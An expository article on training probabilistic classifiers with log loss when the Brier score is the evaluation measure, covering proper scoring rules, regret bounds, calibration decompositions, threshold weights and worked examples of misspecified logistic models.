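# Training on log loss when the Brier score is the measure: when the substitute helps and when it misleads

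## The two scores, and what it means to train on one and be judged by the other

A probabilistic classifier is a model that takes in a description of a case and returns a probability for each possible answer. In the simplest setting the answer is yes or no (rain tomorrow, spam, default on a loan), and the classifier returns one number, q, the probability of yes. A scoring rule assigns a number to how far the forecast was from the outcome. The two best-known scoring rules are the Brier score and log loss. Developers often train a classifier by minimising log loss and then judge it by the Brier score. The Brier score is then called the target metric, and log loss is called a surrogate loss, or proxy.

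Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let q be the forecast probability that it happens. The Brier score is the squared difference between outcome and forecast, (y − q)². Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability forecast for the actual outcome, so it is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. Machine-learning researchers also call log loss cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, and minimising it over a data set is the same as maximum likelihood estimation. For both measures, a model's score on a data set is the average over its cases, and lower is better.

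A forecast of 0.7 has a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not; the log losses are 0.36 and 1.20. A forecast of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69 either way. The two scores differ most when a nearly certain forecast is wrong. If the classifier returns 0.99 and the event does not happen, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.61. If it returns 0.9999 instead, the Brier score barely rises, to 0.9998, but the log loss doubles to 9.21. A forecast of 1 that turns out wrong has a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and an infinite log loss. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* that cases in which the model gave the true outcome a low probability can therefore dominate the log loss of a whole data set.

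Published Brier scores come on two scales. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) sums the squared differences over all categories, so a rain forecast counts the same squared difference twice, once for "rain" and once for "no rain", and the score runs from 0 to 2. Many later authors halve it for yes/no events, but some keep the original, including Kull and Flach (2015) in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*. The ten actual rain forecasts in Brier's paper average 0.19 by his formula and 0.095 by the halved one. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart would have scored best by always forecasting 0.3, which gives 0.42, or 0.21 after halving. The choice of scale doesn't change how models rank, but it can make figures from different papers differ by a factor of two. The figures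 that follow are all on the scale from 0 to 1.

### Why the true probability minimises both

Brier, who worked at the United States Weather Bureau, was concerned with forecasters who were "hedging", that is, announcing something other than what they expected because the verification system scored it better. Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, retells an example that Brier and a co-author gave a year later, in which a forecaster must name a single temperature. If the office counts exact hits, the best policy is to name the most probable temperature. If it averages the absolute errors, the median is best, and if it averages the squared errors, the mean is best. The best announcement therefore depends on the measure as well as the weather. Brier wanted a score under which the best policy is to announce the probability one actually holds.

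Whether a score has this property is a matter of calculus. Suppose the event has true probability p and the forecast is q. With probability p the Brier score will be (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it will be q², so its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

The derivative with respect to q is −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(q − p). It is negative while q lies below p and positive once q lies above, so the expected score is lowest at q = p and nowhere else. For log loss the expected value is

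−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

with derivative −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), or (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). Since q(1 − q) is positive for every q strictly between 0 and 1, the sign again depends only on q − p, and the minimum is again at q = p. The derivatives differ in the factor that multiplies the miss. It is a constant 2 for the Brier score, whereas for log loss it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit towards 0 and 1. (The same factor lies behind the threshold weights of the next section, which measure how heavily a loss counts decisions taken at each probability cut-off.)

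A loss is proper if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper. The error rate, which counts how often q falls on the wrong side of 0.5, is proper but not strictly so: for an event with p = 0.7, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same expected error rate. The absolute difference |y − q| is not proper. Its expected value for that event is 0.42 if the forecast is 0.7 but only 0.30 if the forecast is 1. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, includes as an exercise the proof that absolute loss always pushes the forecast to 0 or 1. Other powers of the absolute difference would not have served Brier as well as the square. With the cube, for example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 minimizes expected loss by announcing 0.75.

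Log loss came from statistics. Good (1992), in *Rational Decisions*, a reprint of a paper from 1952, suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and noted its connection with information theory. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the first clear statement of properness in the modern sense came in 1956 from John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage treated such scores as instruments for drawing out a person's subjective probabilities and described the general form that they take. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a report whose journal version appeared in 2007, made Savage's result rigorous. They also drew a practical lesson from it: since any strictly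 proper score can serve for fitting a model, one can pick the score that suits the problem at hand. (They write scores as rewards, so in their formulas higher is better.)

### Regret

Even a perfect forecast has a positive expected loss when the event itself is uncertain. At q = p the expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which comes to 0.21 for p = 0.7, and the expected log loss is the Shannon entropy −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), here 0.61. No forecaster can get below these floors. Regret is the amount by which a forecast exceeds the floor, that is, its expected loss minus the expected loss of the true probability. For the Brier score the algebra is short:

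p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² − p(1 − p) = (p − q)².

For log loss the same subtraction gives

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which information theorists call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both regrets are zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

Brier regret depends only on the distance between the forecast and the true probability. An error of 0.05 gives a Brier regret of 0.0025 whether the forecast is 0.45 for an event with probability 0.5 or 0.01 for an event with probability 0.06. The log-loss regret is 0.005 for the first forecast and 0.059 for the second, almost twelve times as large. Log loss is sensitive to proportional error, and the second forecast understates the odds of a rare event about sixfold.

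*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) expresses log-loss regret in terms of money. Suppose a bettor knows that an event has probability p = 0.7 and can bet on it at even odds, which imply a probability of 0.5. Under the Kelly rule, a 1956 formula for maximizing the long-run growth rate of a bank, the bettor stakes 2p − 1 = 0.4 of the bank each time. The logarithm of the bank then grows by an average of 0.082 per bet, which is exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between 0.7 and 0.5.

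### Calibration error and refinement error

Nobody can observe the true probability of a single case, so nobody can measure regret directly. But we can count how often the event happened among the cases that received the same forecast q, and call that frequency c. Any proper loss then splits into two parts. Calibration error is the part that would disappear if we replaced each forecast q with its c. Refinement error is the part that would remain, and it arises because the model gave the same forecast to yes cases and no cases. For the Brier score, calibration error is the average of (q − c)² and refinement error is the average of c(1 − c). Silva Filho and colleagues trace the split to a 1963 paper by Sanders for the Brier score, and to DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983 for proper scores in general.

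Kull and Flach work through an example with eight cases. Their model returns 0.9 for four of them, and three of those turn out yes. It returns 0.3 for the other four, and two of those turn out yes. The arithmetic below uses the halved scale.

| Forecast q | Cases | Yes | Frequency c | Calibration error (q − c)² | Refinement error c(1 − c) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.2100 |
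| 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.0400 | 0.2500 | 0.2900 |
| All | 8 | 5 | | 0.03125 | 0.21875 | 0.2500 |

One can check the last column without the split by averaging the scores of the individual cases. In the top row, three cases score 0.01 and one scores 0.81, which averages 0.21. Now suppose a rival model is identical except that it returns 0.4 instead of 0.3. It sorts the cases into the same two groups, so its refinement error is still 0.21875, but its calibration error falls to 0.01625 and its Brier score to 0.235. Log loss splits into the same two parts, with a calibration part of 0.090 for the original model and 0.056 for the rival, and a refinement part of 0.628 for both.

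Refinement error includes avoidable error as well as bad luck. In the example, two of the four cases with forecast 0.9 were certain to be yes and the other two were coin tosses, and a feature that the model did not use would have told them apart. A model that used the feature would reach a Brier score of 0.1875, the floor for these cases. The original model's average regret is therefore 0.0625. Half of that is calibration error. The other half, which Kull and Flach call grouping loss, comes from giving unlike cases the same forecast. Relabelling can remove only the calibration half.

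Real classifiers seldom return exactly the same q twice, so analysts sort forecasts into bins or assume that c varies smoothly with q. The measured calibration error, unlike the total score, depends somewhat on how they do this.

### Where a substitute can enter

Most classifiers first compute the logit, z = ln(q/(1 − q)), which can be any real number, and then convert it to q by the formula q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 corresponds to a q of 0.5, a logit of 2.20 to 0.9 and a logit of 4.60 to 0.99. Training adjusts the parameters that determine the logit in small steps, each of which should lower the average loss on the training data.

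Substitutes are most familiar as the loss minimised in these steps, and log loss is the usual choice for neural networks. For some targets, a substitute is close to unavoidable. Kull and Flach give the example of the error rate, which changes only when a case crosses the decision boundary; most small steps leave it unchanged, so the optimiser has no slope to follow. The Brier score, however, varies smoothly with the parameters, and developers can train on it directly, so they need some other reason to train on log loss instead.

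A second decision is when to stop training. Long training on limited data tends to fit the noise, so developers commonly track a score on held-out cases and keep the version of the model with the lowest score. They can train on log loss and track the Brier score, or the reverse, and the two scores may not reach their lowest points at the same time.

Developers also train several models, with different settings or designs, and keep one. Kull and Flach call the measure that will matter in deployment the obvious choice for selecting that model. Selection only compares finished models, so it does not require a loss that is convenient to minimise. When the target is the Brier score, developers therefore have no computational need to select by log loss instead.

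The last opening is recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities using held-out data. A common method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single constant T. With T = 2, the forecasts in the table change from 0.9 to 0.75 and from 0.3 to 0.40. The two groups stay separate, so the refinement error does not change, while the calibration error drops from 0.031 to 0.005. Choosing T means minimising a loss. Silva Filho and colleagues report that most recalibration methods use log loss, with the notable exception of isotonic calibration, which fits a rising step function to the forecasts and uses the Brier score. On the eight cases above, log loss is lowest at a temperature of about 2.38 and the Brier score at about 2.44, and the resulting Brier scores differ by 0.00002.

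These decisions are independent. A team might train on log loss, use the Brier score to decide when to stop training and which model to select, and then recalibrate on log loss. An experiment that varies only the training loss leaves the other three decisions untested.

The true probability minimises both scores, but strict properness describes only this best possible forecast, and trained models miss it. The two scores can disagree about which imperfect forecast is better. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1 and two models forecast 0.01 and 0.2. Their Brier regrets are 0.0081 and 0.0100, so 0.01 is the better forecast by that measure. Their log-loss regrets are 0.144 and 0.037, so by log loss 0.2 is better, by a factor of about four. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. They add that in finite samples different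 proper scores also affect the fitted model differently, even though all of them identify the same truth in the limit.

How much training on log loss worsens the Brier score therefore depends on why the model's probabilities are wrong. The model family may be misspecified, meaning that no member of it matches the true probabilities, or the model may have been trained on too few cases. With too few cases, training on log loss can even give a better Brier score than training on the Brier score itself, because the loss that defines the target does not always give the best estimate of it from a small sample.

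## What follows when the model can express the truth and data are unlimited

Suppose that a model family contains the true probabilities, so that for some setting of the parameters the forecast q(x) equals the true probability p(x) for every case x. Suppose also that data are unlimited, so that the average training loss equals the expected loss. Then minimising log loss gives the same model as minimising the Brier score.

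### The shared minimiser

A model's expected loss is an average over kinds of case, weighted by how common each kind is. For each kind of case x, the model forecasts q(x) for an event with probability p(x), and under a strictly proper loss the expected loss is lowest only when q(x) = p(x). The true probabilities therefore minimise the loss on every kind of case at once, without any trade-off between them. A different model could reach the same average only if it differed from the truth just on cases that practically never occur. This argument uses only strict properness, so all strictly proper losses share the same minimiser. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) build their whole treatment on this property in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*.

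For example, suppose it rains on 60% of cloudy mornings and 5% of clear ones, and the model has one free probability for each kind of morning. With unlimited data, minimizing either loss gives forecasts of 0.60 and 0.05. With a model this simple, the two losses agree even on a small sample. If it rained on 13 of 20 cloudy mornings, the average loss over those mornings has the same formula as the expected loss, with 13/20 in place of p, so both losses give 0.65. The fits can differ only when the model links its forecasts for different cases, for instance through a shared slope, and cannot match all the observed frequencies at once.

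Since trained models miss this shared minimum, one also wants to know how much Brier regret can remain once log-loss regret is small.

### Regret as an integral over cut-offs

Write ℓ₁(q) for the loss when the event happens and ℓ₀(q) for the loss when it does not. The expected loss is pℓ₁(q) + (1 − p)ℓ₀(q). If the loss is smooth and proper, the slope of this expression must be zero at q = p, whatever p is:

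pℓ₁′(p) + (1 − p)ℓ₀′(p) = 0.

Hence −ℓ₁′(p)/(1 − p) equals ℓ₀′(p)/p. Call their common value w(p). At any forecast q we can now replace ℓ₁′(q) by −(1 − q)w(q) and ℓ₀′(q) by q w(q), and the slope of the expected loss becomes

−p(1 − q)w(q) + (1 − p)q w(q) = (q − p)w(q).

So for every smooth proper loss the slope is the miss, q − p, times a weight that does not depend on p. The weight is 2 for the Brier score and 1/(q(1 − q)) for log loss, the two factors found in the previous section. Regret is zero at q = p, and adding up the slope from p to q gives

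regret = ∫ |p − c| w(c) dc, taken over all c between q and p.

With w(c) = 2 the integral is (p − q)², and with w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)) it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same two regrets as before. (Buja and colleagues print the Brier weight as 1, because they ignore constant factors. Comparisons between the two losses need the factor 2.)

### Decision makers with different costs

The variable c is the probability at which someone changes a decision. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of Alice, who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 unit with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with it and nothing without it. The wrong choice therefore adds 2 units to her loss on a dry day and 3 in the rain. Dividing each by their total of 5 gives 0.4 and 0.6, and comparing expected losses shows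 that Alice should carry the umbrella when the probability of rain is above 0.4.

Any choice between two actions can be rescaled so that a false alarm has a loss of c and a miss has a loss of 1 − c. The expected loss is c(1 − p) from acting and (1 − c)p from not acting, which is larger by p − c. Someone who knew p would therefore act whenever p was above c. Someone who relies on the forecast acts whenever q is above c, and so chooses wrongly only if c lies between q and p. The mistake adds |p − c| to the expected loss. If the true probability of rain is 0.3 and Alice's cut-off is 0.4, a forecast of 0.5 leads her to carry the umbrella when she should leave it, which adds 0.1 to her expected loss. A forecast of 0.1 is equally far from the truth but adds nothing, because it is below her cut-off, as the true probability is.

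The regret integral adds up these extra costs over a population of decision makers. The threshold weight w(c) combines how many of them have a cut-off near c with how much they have at stake. M. J. Schervish established this interpretation for proper losses in general in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), Flores, Schiff and colleagues trace the integral formula to a 1966 paper by Shuford and co-authors, and credit Schervish with recognising the decision problems inside it. The error rate is an extreme case, with all the weight on the cut-off 0.5.

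For the Brier score, Levinstein describes the decision makers as bettors. Each can buy a ticket that pays $2 if the event happens, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the forecast is 0.5. The ticket is worth $1.40 on average, but a bettor who trusts the forecast refuses any price above $1.00. One price in five falls between $1.00 and $1.40, and the bettor misses an average gain of $0.20 by refusing it, so the expected loss is $0.04, which equals the Brier regret, (0.7 − 0.5)².

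Flores and colleagues point out that log loss corresponds to a population whose cut-offs are spread evenly on the log-odds scale. Log loss puts a total weight of 2.31 on cut-offs from 0.001 to 0.01, slightly more than the 2.20 it puts on cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.5. The Brier score puts weights of 0.018 and 0.8 on the same two ranges. Because log-odds run from minus infinity to plus infinity, the total weight of log loss is infinite, and most of it lies on cut-offs very close to 0 or 1.

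Whether it makes sense to weight extreme cut-offs so heavily depends on the decision. Levinstein considers the probability that a person's house will burn down next year. Someone who puts it at 0.01 will pay far more for insurance than someone who puts it at 0.0001, so log loss is a reasonable guide in that range. But hardly anybody would act differently on one in a million than on one in ten million, and log loss still gives that difference substantial weight.

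The range of relevant cut-offs can be narrow. Guidelines recommend the drug tamoxifen to women whose estimated risk of breast cancer exceeds a threshold, and two published thresholds are 1.66% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared two risk models built with XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, and tuned one of them to a cut-off of 2%. The tuned model had a much worse Brier score (0.0415 against 0.0263), but a better one when they restricted the score to cut-offs between 1.66% and 3% (0.000545 against 0.000662). The restricted score is also proper, but not strictly proper.

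The decision reading also assumes that people take the forecast at face value and compare it with their own cut-off. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, give an example in which this assumption determines which model is better. A decision tree has a Brier score of 0.24, and a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats the features as independent, has 0.33. With costs spread uniformly, users who take the probabilities at face value do better with the tree. If users instead look only at the ranking, and class as positive a share of cases that matches their cost ratio, the expected loss is 0.188 with naive Bayes and 0.248 with the tree. A bad Brier score may therefore come from badly scaled probabilities even when the ranking is useful.

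### Brier regret is at most half the log-loss regret

The product c(1 − c) is never more than 1/4, so the log-loss weight is never less than 4. At every cut-off it is at least twice the Brier weight. Both regrets integrate the same quantity |p − c| over the same interval, and it follows that

(p − q)² ≤ ½ [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The inequality holds for each case, so it holds for averages over cases. As a model's log-loss regret goes to zero, its Brier regret does too.

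*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2012) derives the same inequality. It calls a loss λ-strongly proper if its regret is always at least (λ/2)(p − q)², and shows that log loss meets this condition with λ = 4. It then applies the inequality to ranking error, the chance that a model scores a random no case above a random yes case, and proves that a model with low log-loss regret has close to the lowest possible ranking error. The inequality is the two-outcome case of Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory.

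The factor of one half in the bound cannot be reduced. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the Brier regret is 0.0100 and half the log-loss regret is 0.0102. The bound is much looser for rare events. When q is close to p, log-loss regret is about 1/(2p(1 − p)) times Brier regret. This ratio is 2 at p = 0.5, 5.6 at p = 0.1 and 50.5 at p = 0.01.

The bound carries over to more than two classes. By Pinsker's inequality, log-loss regret is at least half the square of the total absolute error across classes. Forecasts and true probabilities both sum to 1, so the overestimates and the underestimates have the same total, a. The total absolute error is therefore 2a, and log-loss regret is at least 2a². The squared errors sum to at most 2a², because their sum is largest when all the overestimation falls on one class and all the underestimation on another. The regret of Brier's original score, which sums over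 classes, is therefore at most the log-loss regret, and halving both gives the bound above. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) quotes a weaker constant for log loss with many classes, under which the summed squared error could be as much as twice the log-loss regret.

### Painsky and Wornell's theorem

The Brier score is one of many targets for which log loss gives such a guarantee. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function*, a conference paper, proved a general version, and Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, give the full treatment. Their theorem covers any loss for yes/no events that is strictly proper, smooth and convex in the forecast, and that charges nothing for a certain forecast that turns out right. (They also impose a mild condition on how fast the loss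 may grow near 0 and 1.) For any such loss, and any constant C greater than half its weight at the cut-off 0.5,

regret ≤ C × log-loss regret.

They recommend log loss on this ground to forecasters who do not know which measure their users will apply.

The Brier weight at 0.5 is 2, so C may be any number above 1, and the theorem gives (p − q)² ≤ log-loss regret. This bound is half as strong as the one derived directly from the weights. Painsky and Wornell remark in the conference paper that the constant looks "untight".

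The bound is loose because the theorem is general. The theorem uses only one fact about the size of the target's weight, its value at 0.5, and relies on convexity to limit how fast the weight can rise towards 0 and 1. For q below 0.5, convexity implies that w(q) is at most w(0.5)/(2q). One loss that reaches this limit equals q when the event does not happen and q − 1 − ln q when it does. It is strictly proper and convex, and its weight is 1/q, which equals the Brier weight of 2 at q = 0.5. Near 0, however, 1/q is almost identical to the log-loss weight, so for small p and q the two regrets are nearly equal and no constant below 1 is valid. The theorem has to give this loss and the Brier score the same constant because their weights are equal at 0.5.

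### No bound in the other direction

A low Brier regret guarantees nothing about log-loss regret. The ratio of the log-loss weight to the Brier weight is 1/(2c(1 − c)), which is 2 at a cut-off of 0.5, about 50 at 0.01, about 5,000 at 0.0001, and has no upper limit. Consider an event with true probability 0.01:

| Forecast q | Brier regret | Log-loss regret | Half the log-loss regret |
|---|---|---|---|
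| 0.05 | 0.0016 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.082 | 0.041 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0001 | 0.174 | 0.087 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | infinite | infinite |

However far the forecast falls, its distance from the truth cannot exceed 0.01, so its Brier regret cannot exceed 0.0001. Its log-loss regret grows without limit. Painsky and Wornell note that a forecaster who minimises squared error may reasonably give very rare events a probability of zero, and will then have an infinite log loss as soon as one of them happens. (Their test data, Australian rain forecasts to which a later section returns, contain such cases.)

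A reverse bound exists if the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. If p and q both lie between 0.01 and 0.99, the ratio of the weights is at most 50.5, so log-loss regret is at most 50.5 times Brier regret. Painsky and Wornell make a similar assumption when they extend their theorem to performance on new data, because their method needs a bounded loss.

The two scores rank the forecasts in the top two rows in opposite orders, as they did with the pair at the end of the previous section. The forecast of 0.0001 has about a sixteenth of the Brier regret of 0.05, but its log loss regret is higher, at 0.036 against 0.025.

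The weights explain the reversal. A forecast of 0.05 misleads everyone whose cut-off lies between 0.01 and 0.05, while a forecast of 0.0001 misleads those with cut-offs between 0.0001 and 0.01. The Brier score measures these ranges in probability, which makes the upper range about four times as wide as the lower one. The average mistake in the upper range also does about four times as much harm. In log-odds, the lower range is wider, at 4.62 units against 1.65. The average mistake there does only about half as much harm (0.008 against 0.015), but the range is wide enough that the total harm is still greater.

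Someone who buys insurance when the risk exceeds one in a thousand would decide wrongly using the forecast of 0.0001 and correctly using 0.05. The reverse is true for someone who takes a precaution only when the risk exceeds 3%. Log loss and the Brier score are both valid measures of these errors, but they weight them differently.

### What the bound does not give

The bound is useful only when log-loss regret is small. An average log-loss regret of 0.02 guarantees a Brier regret of at most 0.01, so the forecasts differ from the true probabilities by at most 0.1 in root mean square. Reducing that limit to 0.01 requires cutting the log-loss regret a hundredfold, to 0.0002. A log-loss regret of 0.5 guarantees only that the Brier regret is at most 0.25, and always forecasting 0.5 guarantees the same.

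Users who care about one decision get a similar guarantee. For a person with cut-off c, the extra loss from relying on the forecast is at most |p − q|, because the forecast leads to the wrong decision only if c lies between p and q. Buja and colleagues prove a bound of this type for a broad class of proper losses. If the weight is at least 1 everywhere, the square of the extra loss is at most twice the regret. Log loss has a minimum weight of 4, which tightens the bound to half the regret.

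Developers cannot observe regret, but a version of the bound applies to scores they can compute. If we set p = 1 for cases that turned out yes and p = 0 for the rest, each regret becomes the score itself, so on any data set the average Brier score is at most half the average log loss. A log loss of 0.3 guarantees a Brier score of at most 0.15. This may be enough for a task on which a model can be nearly certain and right, but it may be uninformative for a rare event. If 5% of cases are yes, always forecasting 0.05 has an expected log loss of 0.199, which guarantees a Brier score below 0.10, while the actual score is 0.0475.

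The bound also doesn't show which of two models has the lower Brier regret. If their log-loss regrets are 0.025 and 0.036, it caps their Brier regrets at 0.012 and 0.018, but either model could have the lower Brier regret. The forecasts of 0.05 and 0.0001 in the table have exactly these log-loss regrets, and the one with the higher cap has the lower Brier regret. If a model family contained only those two forecasts, training on log loss would select 0.05, even with unlimited data, and its Brier regret would be sixteen times that of the other forecast. The true value, 0.01, minimises both losses, but this family excludes it, just as a straight-line model excludes the truth when the real relationship is curved.

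## What changes when the model cannot express the truth

Logistic regression makes the logit a linear function of the features. If the true log-odds follow a curve, no setting of the model's parameters gives the true probabilities, and the model is misspecified. Most models of real data are misspecified to some degree.

With unlimited data, training still leads to the member of the family with the lowest expected loss, but which member that is now depends on the loss. More data brings a trained model closer to the best fit for its own training loss, but it doesn't bring the best fits for different losses closer together. The best Brier fit has, by definition, the lowest expected Brier score in the family, so even with unlimited data, a model trained on log loss can at best match that score.

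### The balance behind each fit

Consider a logistic model with one feature x and one parameter θ, so that q = σ(θx), where σ is the function that converts a logit to a probability. As before, the slope of the expected loss with respect to the forecast is (q − p)w(q), where w is the threshold weight. A small change in θ changes the forecast at the rate x q(1 − q). By the chain rule, the slope with respect to θ is the average over cases of

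x(q − p) w(q) q(1 − q),

and at the best fit this average is zero. The log-loss weight is 1/(q(1 − q)), which cancels the last factor. The log-loss fit therefore satisfies

average of x(p − q) = 0.

The Brier weight is a constant 2, so the factor stays, and the Brier fit satisfies

average of x(p − q)q(1 − q) = 0.

Buja and colleagues give the general form of the condition for any number of features, with one equation for each.

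Both equations require the overestimates to offset the underestimates, but the Brier equation also weights each error by q(1 − q). This weight is 0.25 at a forecast of 0.5 and 0.0099 at 0.99, so an error at 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as an equal error at 0.99. In the log-loss equation the two count the same. The weight arises because the logistic curve is nearly flat near 0 and 1, where changing the logit barely changes the probability and so barely improves the Brier score. Log loss penalises errors near 0 and 1 heavily enough to cancel this weight exactly.

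If a model family cannot fit both moderate and extreme probabilities well, the Brier fit will be more accurate than the log-loss fit where its forecasts are moderate. The log-loss fit has smaller log-odds errors at the extremes, where the Brier fit may be far off in log-odds.

The two fits also differ in their average forecast. Most logistic models include an intercept, which acts as a feature equal to 1 in every case. The log-loss condition for that feature is that p − q averages zero, so the average forecast matches the overall frequency of the event. The Brier condition weights p − q by q(1 − q) before averaging, so the Brier fit's average forecast can be too high or too low.

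### An example with two groups

Suppose 90% of cases have x = 1 and a true probability of 0.8, and the other 10% have x = 8 and a true probability of 0.9. The model is q = σ(θx), with no intercept. It needs θ = 1.386 to match the large group and θ = 0.275 to match the small one, so it cannot match both.

| Training loss | θ | Forecast at x = 1 (truth 0.8) | Forecast at x = 8 (truth 0.9) | Brier regret | Log-loss regret |
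|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.904 | 0.712 | 0.9993 | 0.0080 | 0.058 |
| Brier score | 1.386 | 0.800 | 0.99998 | 0.0010 | 0.078 |

Each fit does better than the other on the score it was trained to minimize. At θ = 0.904, the large group's forecast is too low by 0.088, which contributes 0.9 × 1 × 0.088 = 0.079 to the log-loss balance. The small group's forecast is too high by 0.099, which contributes 0.1 × 8 × 0.099, also 0.079. The small group contributes as much as the large one because its x is eight times as large.

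In the Brier balance at the same θ, the large group's contribution is multiplied by 0.205 and the small group's by 0.0007. The small group's contribution then does almost nothing to hold θ down, so θ rises in the Brier fit until the large group's forecast is practically exact. The small group's forecast gets worse, but it was already so close to 1 that its squared error rises only from 0.0099 to 0.0100.

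That move increases the log loss on the small group's no cases, which are 1% of all cases. The log-loss fit gives the true outcome in those cases a probability of about 0.0007, for a log loss of 7.2. The Brier fit gives it about 0.000015, for a log loss of 11.1. The difference adds about 0.039 to the average log loss, while the better forecasts for the large group reduce it by only 0.018.

In relative terms, the two models differ less in Brier score than in regret. Forecasting the true probabilities would still give a Brier score of 0.153 on these cases, so the observed scores would be about 0.161 for the log-loss fit and 0.154 for the Brier fit, a difference of about 4%.

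A team that trained on log loss can make up the difference in Brier score by recalibrating or by using a better model. Recalibration divides every logit by a temperature T, which here has the same effect as dividing θ by T. Choosing T by the Brier score gives T = 0.65 and reproduces the Brier fit exactly. In a model with many parameters, a single temperature can recover only part of the difference. With an intercept, the model q = σ(1.270 + 0.116x) matches both groups and minimizes both losses.

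### Symmetries that make the choice harmless

In the working paper *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (2015; journal version 2016), the economists Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger determine when the choice between two losses makes no difference even though the model is wrong. One is log loss, and the other is the loss with threshold weight 1/c from the previous section, which emphasises low cut-offs and so suits people for whom a miss is much worse than a false alarm. They blend the two, with a share λ for the asymmetric loss, and work out how the best-fit θ moves as λ goes from 0 to 1.

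For a logistic model, the blend's condition is that x(p − q)(1 − λq) averages zero. The best fit is the same for every λ if three symmetries hold:

- The true probability at −x is one minus the true probability at x.
- The model's forecasts have the same property, as those of a logistic model without an intercept do.
- The distribution of x is symmetric about zero.

Their theorem also requires the model's overestimates and underestimates to balance on each side of zero. The logistic model meets this requirement because of the symmetries. The product x(p − q) is the same at x and −x, and the forecasts at the two points add up to 1. The factor 1 − λq averages to the constant 1 − λ/2 over each pair, so the condition reduces to the one for log loss. Elliott and colleagues call the symmetry conditions quite restrictive and expect real data to violate them.

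Even when the symmetries hold, log loss and the Brier score can give different values of θ. The Brier factor q(1 − q) is the same at x and −x, so pairing the two points doesn't make it constant. Suppose we add a mirror image of every case in the two-group example, with a true probability of 0.2 at x = −1 and 0.1 at x = −8. All three symmetries then hold, and log loss and the asymmetric loss both give θ = 0.904, but the Brier score still gives 1.386.

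Agreement between the Brier score and log loss depends more on the range of the forecasts. If all the forecasts lie between 0.3 and 0.7, q(1 − q) varies only between 0.21 and 0.25, so the two balance equations are nearly the same.

### Simulated examples

Elliott and colleagues also fitted q = σ(θx) to simulated data whose true log-odds followed a curve. They first computed the best fits from samples of a million cases. They then fitted the model to only 120 cases, forecast the next one, and moved the 120-case window forward until they had 100 forecasts. They repeated this second procedure 10,000 times for each design. The last column below is the share of those repetitions in which training on the Brier score gave a better Brier score than training on log loss.

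| True log-odds | Range of x (uniform) | θ from log loss | θ from Brier score | Brier training better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5x + 0.2x³ | −2.5 to 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 76% |
| −0.5x + 0.2x² | −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.44 | −0.44 | 44% |
| −0.5x + 0.2x³ | −1 to 4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 75% |
| √x | 0 to 10 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 47% |

In the top two rows, the best fits under log loss and the Brier score agree to two decimals. Only the top row satisfies the symmetry conditions, so symmetry cannot fully explain the agreement. The forecasts are moderate in both rows, between 0.37 and 0.63 in the first and between 0.25 and 0.75 in the second. In the bottom two rows, the log-loss forecasts reach 0.92 and 0.99, and the two fits differ.

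The square-root design works like the two-group example. A straight line through the origin is too low for small x and too high for large x. The overestimates occur where the forecasts are near 1, so they get little weight in the Brier balance, and the Brier fit has a steeper slope than the log-loss fit.

The differences in θ look large but have little effect on the Brier score. In the square-root design, integrating the squared errors over x with the estimates in the table gives Brier regrets of about 0.0037 for the log-loss fit and 0.0026 for the Brier fit. Perfect forecasts would score about 0.105 there, so training on the Brier score instead of log loss improves the score by about 0.001, or around 1%. The gain is also about 0.001 in the design with x from −1 to 4.

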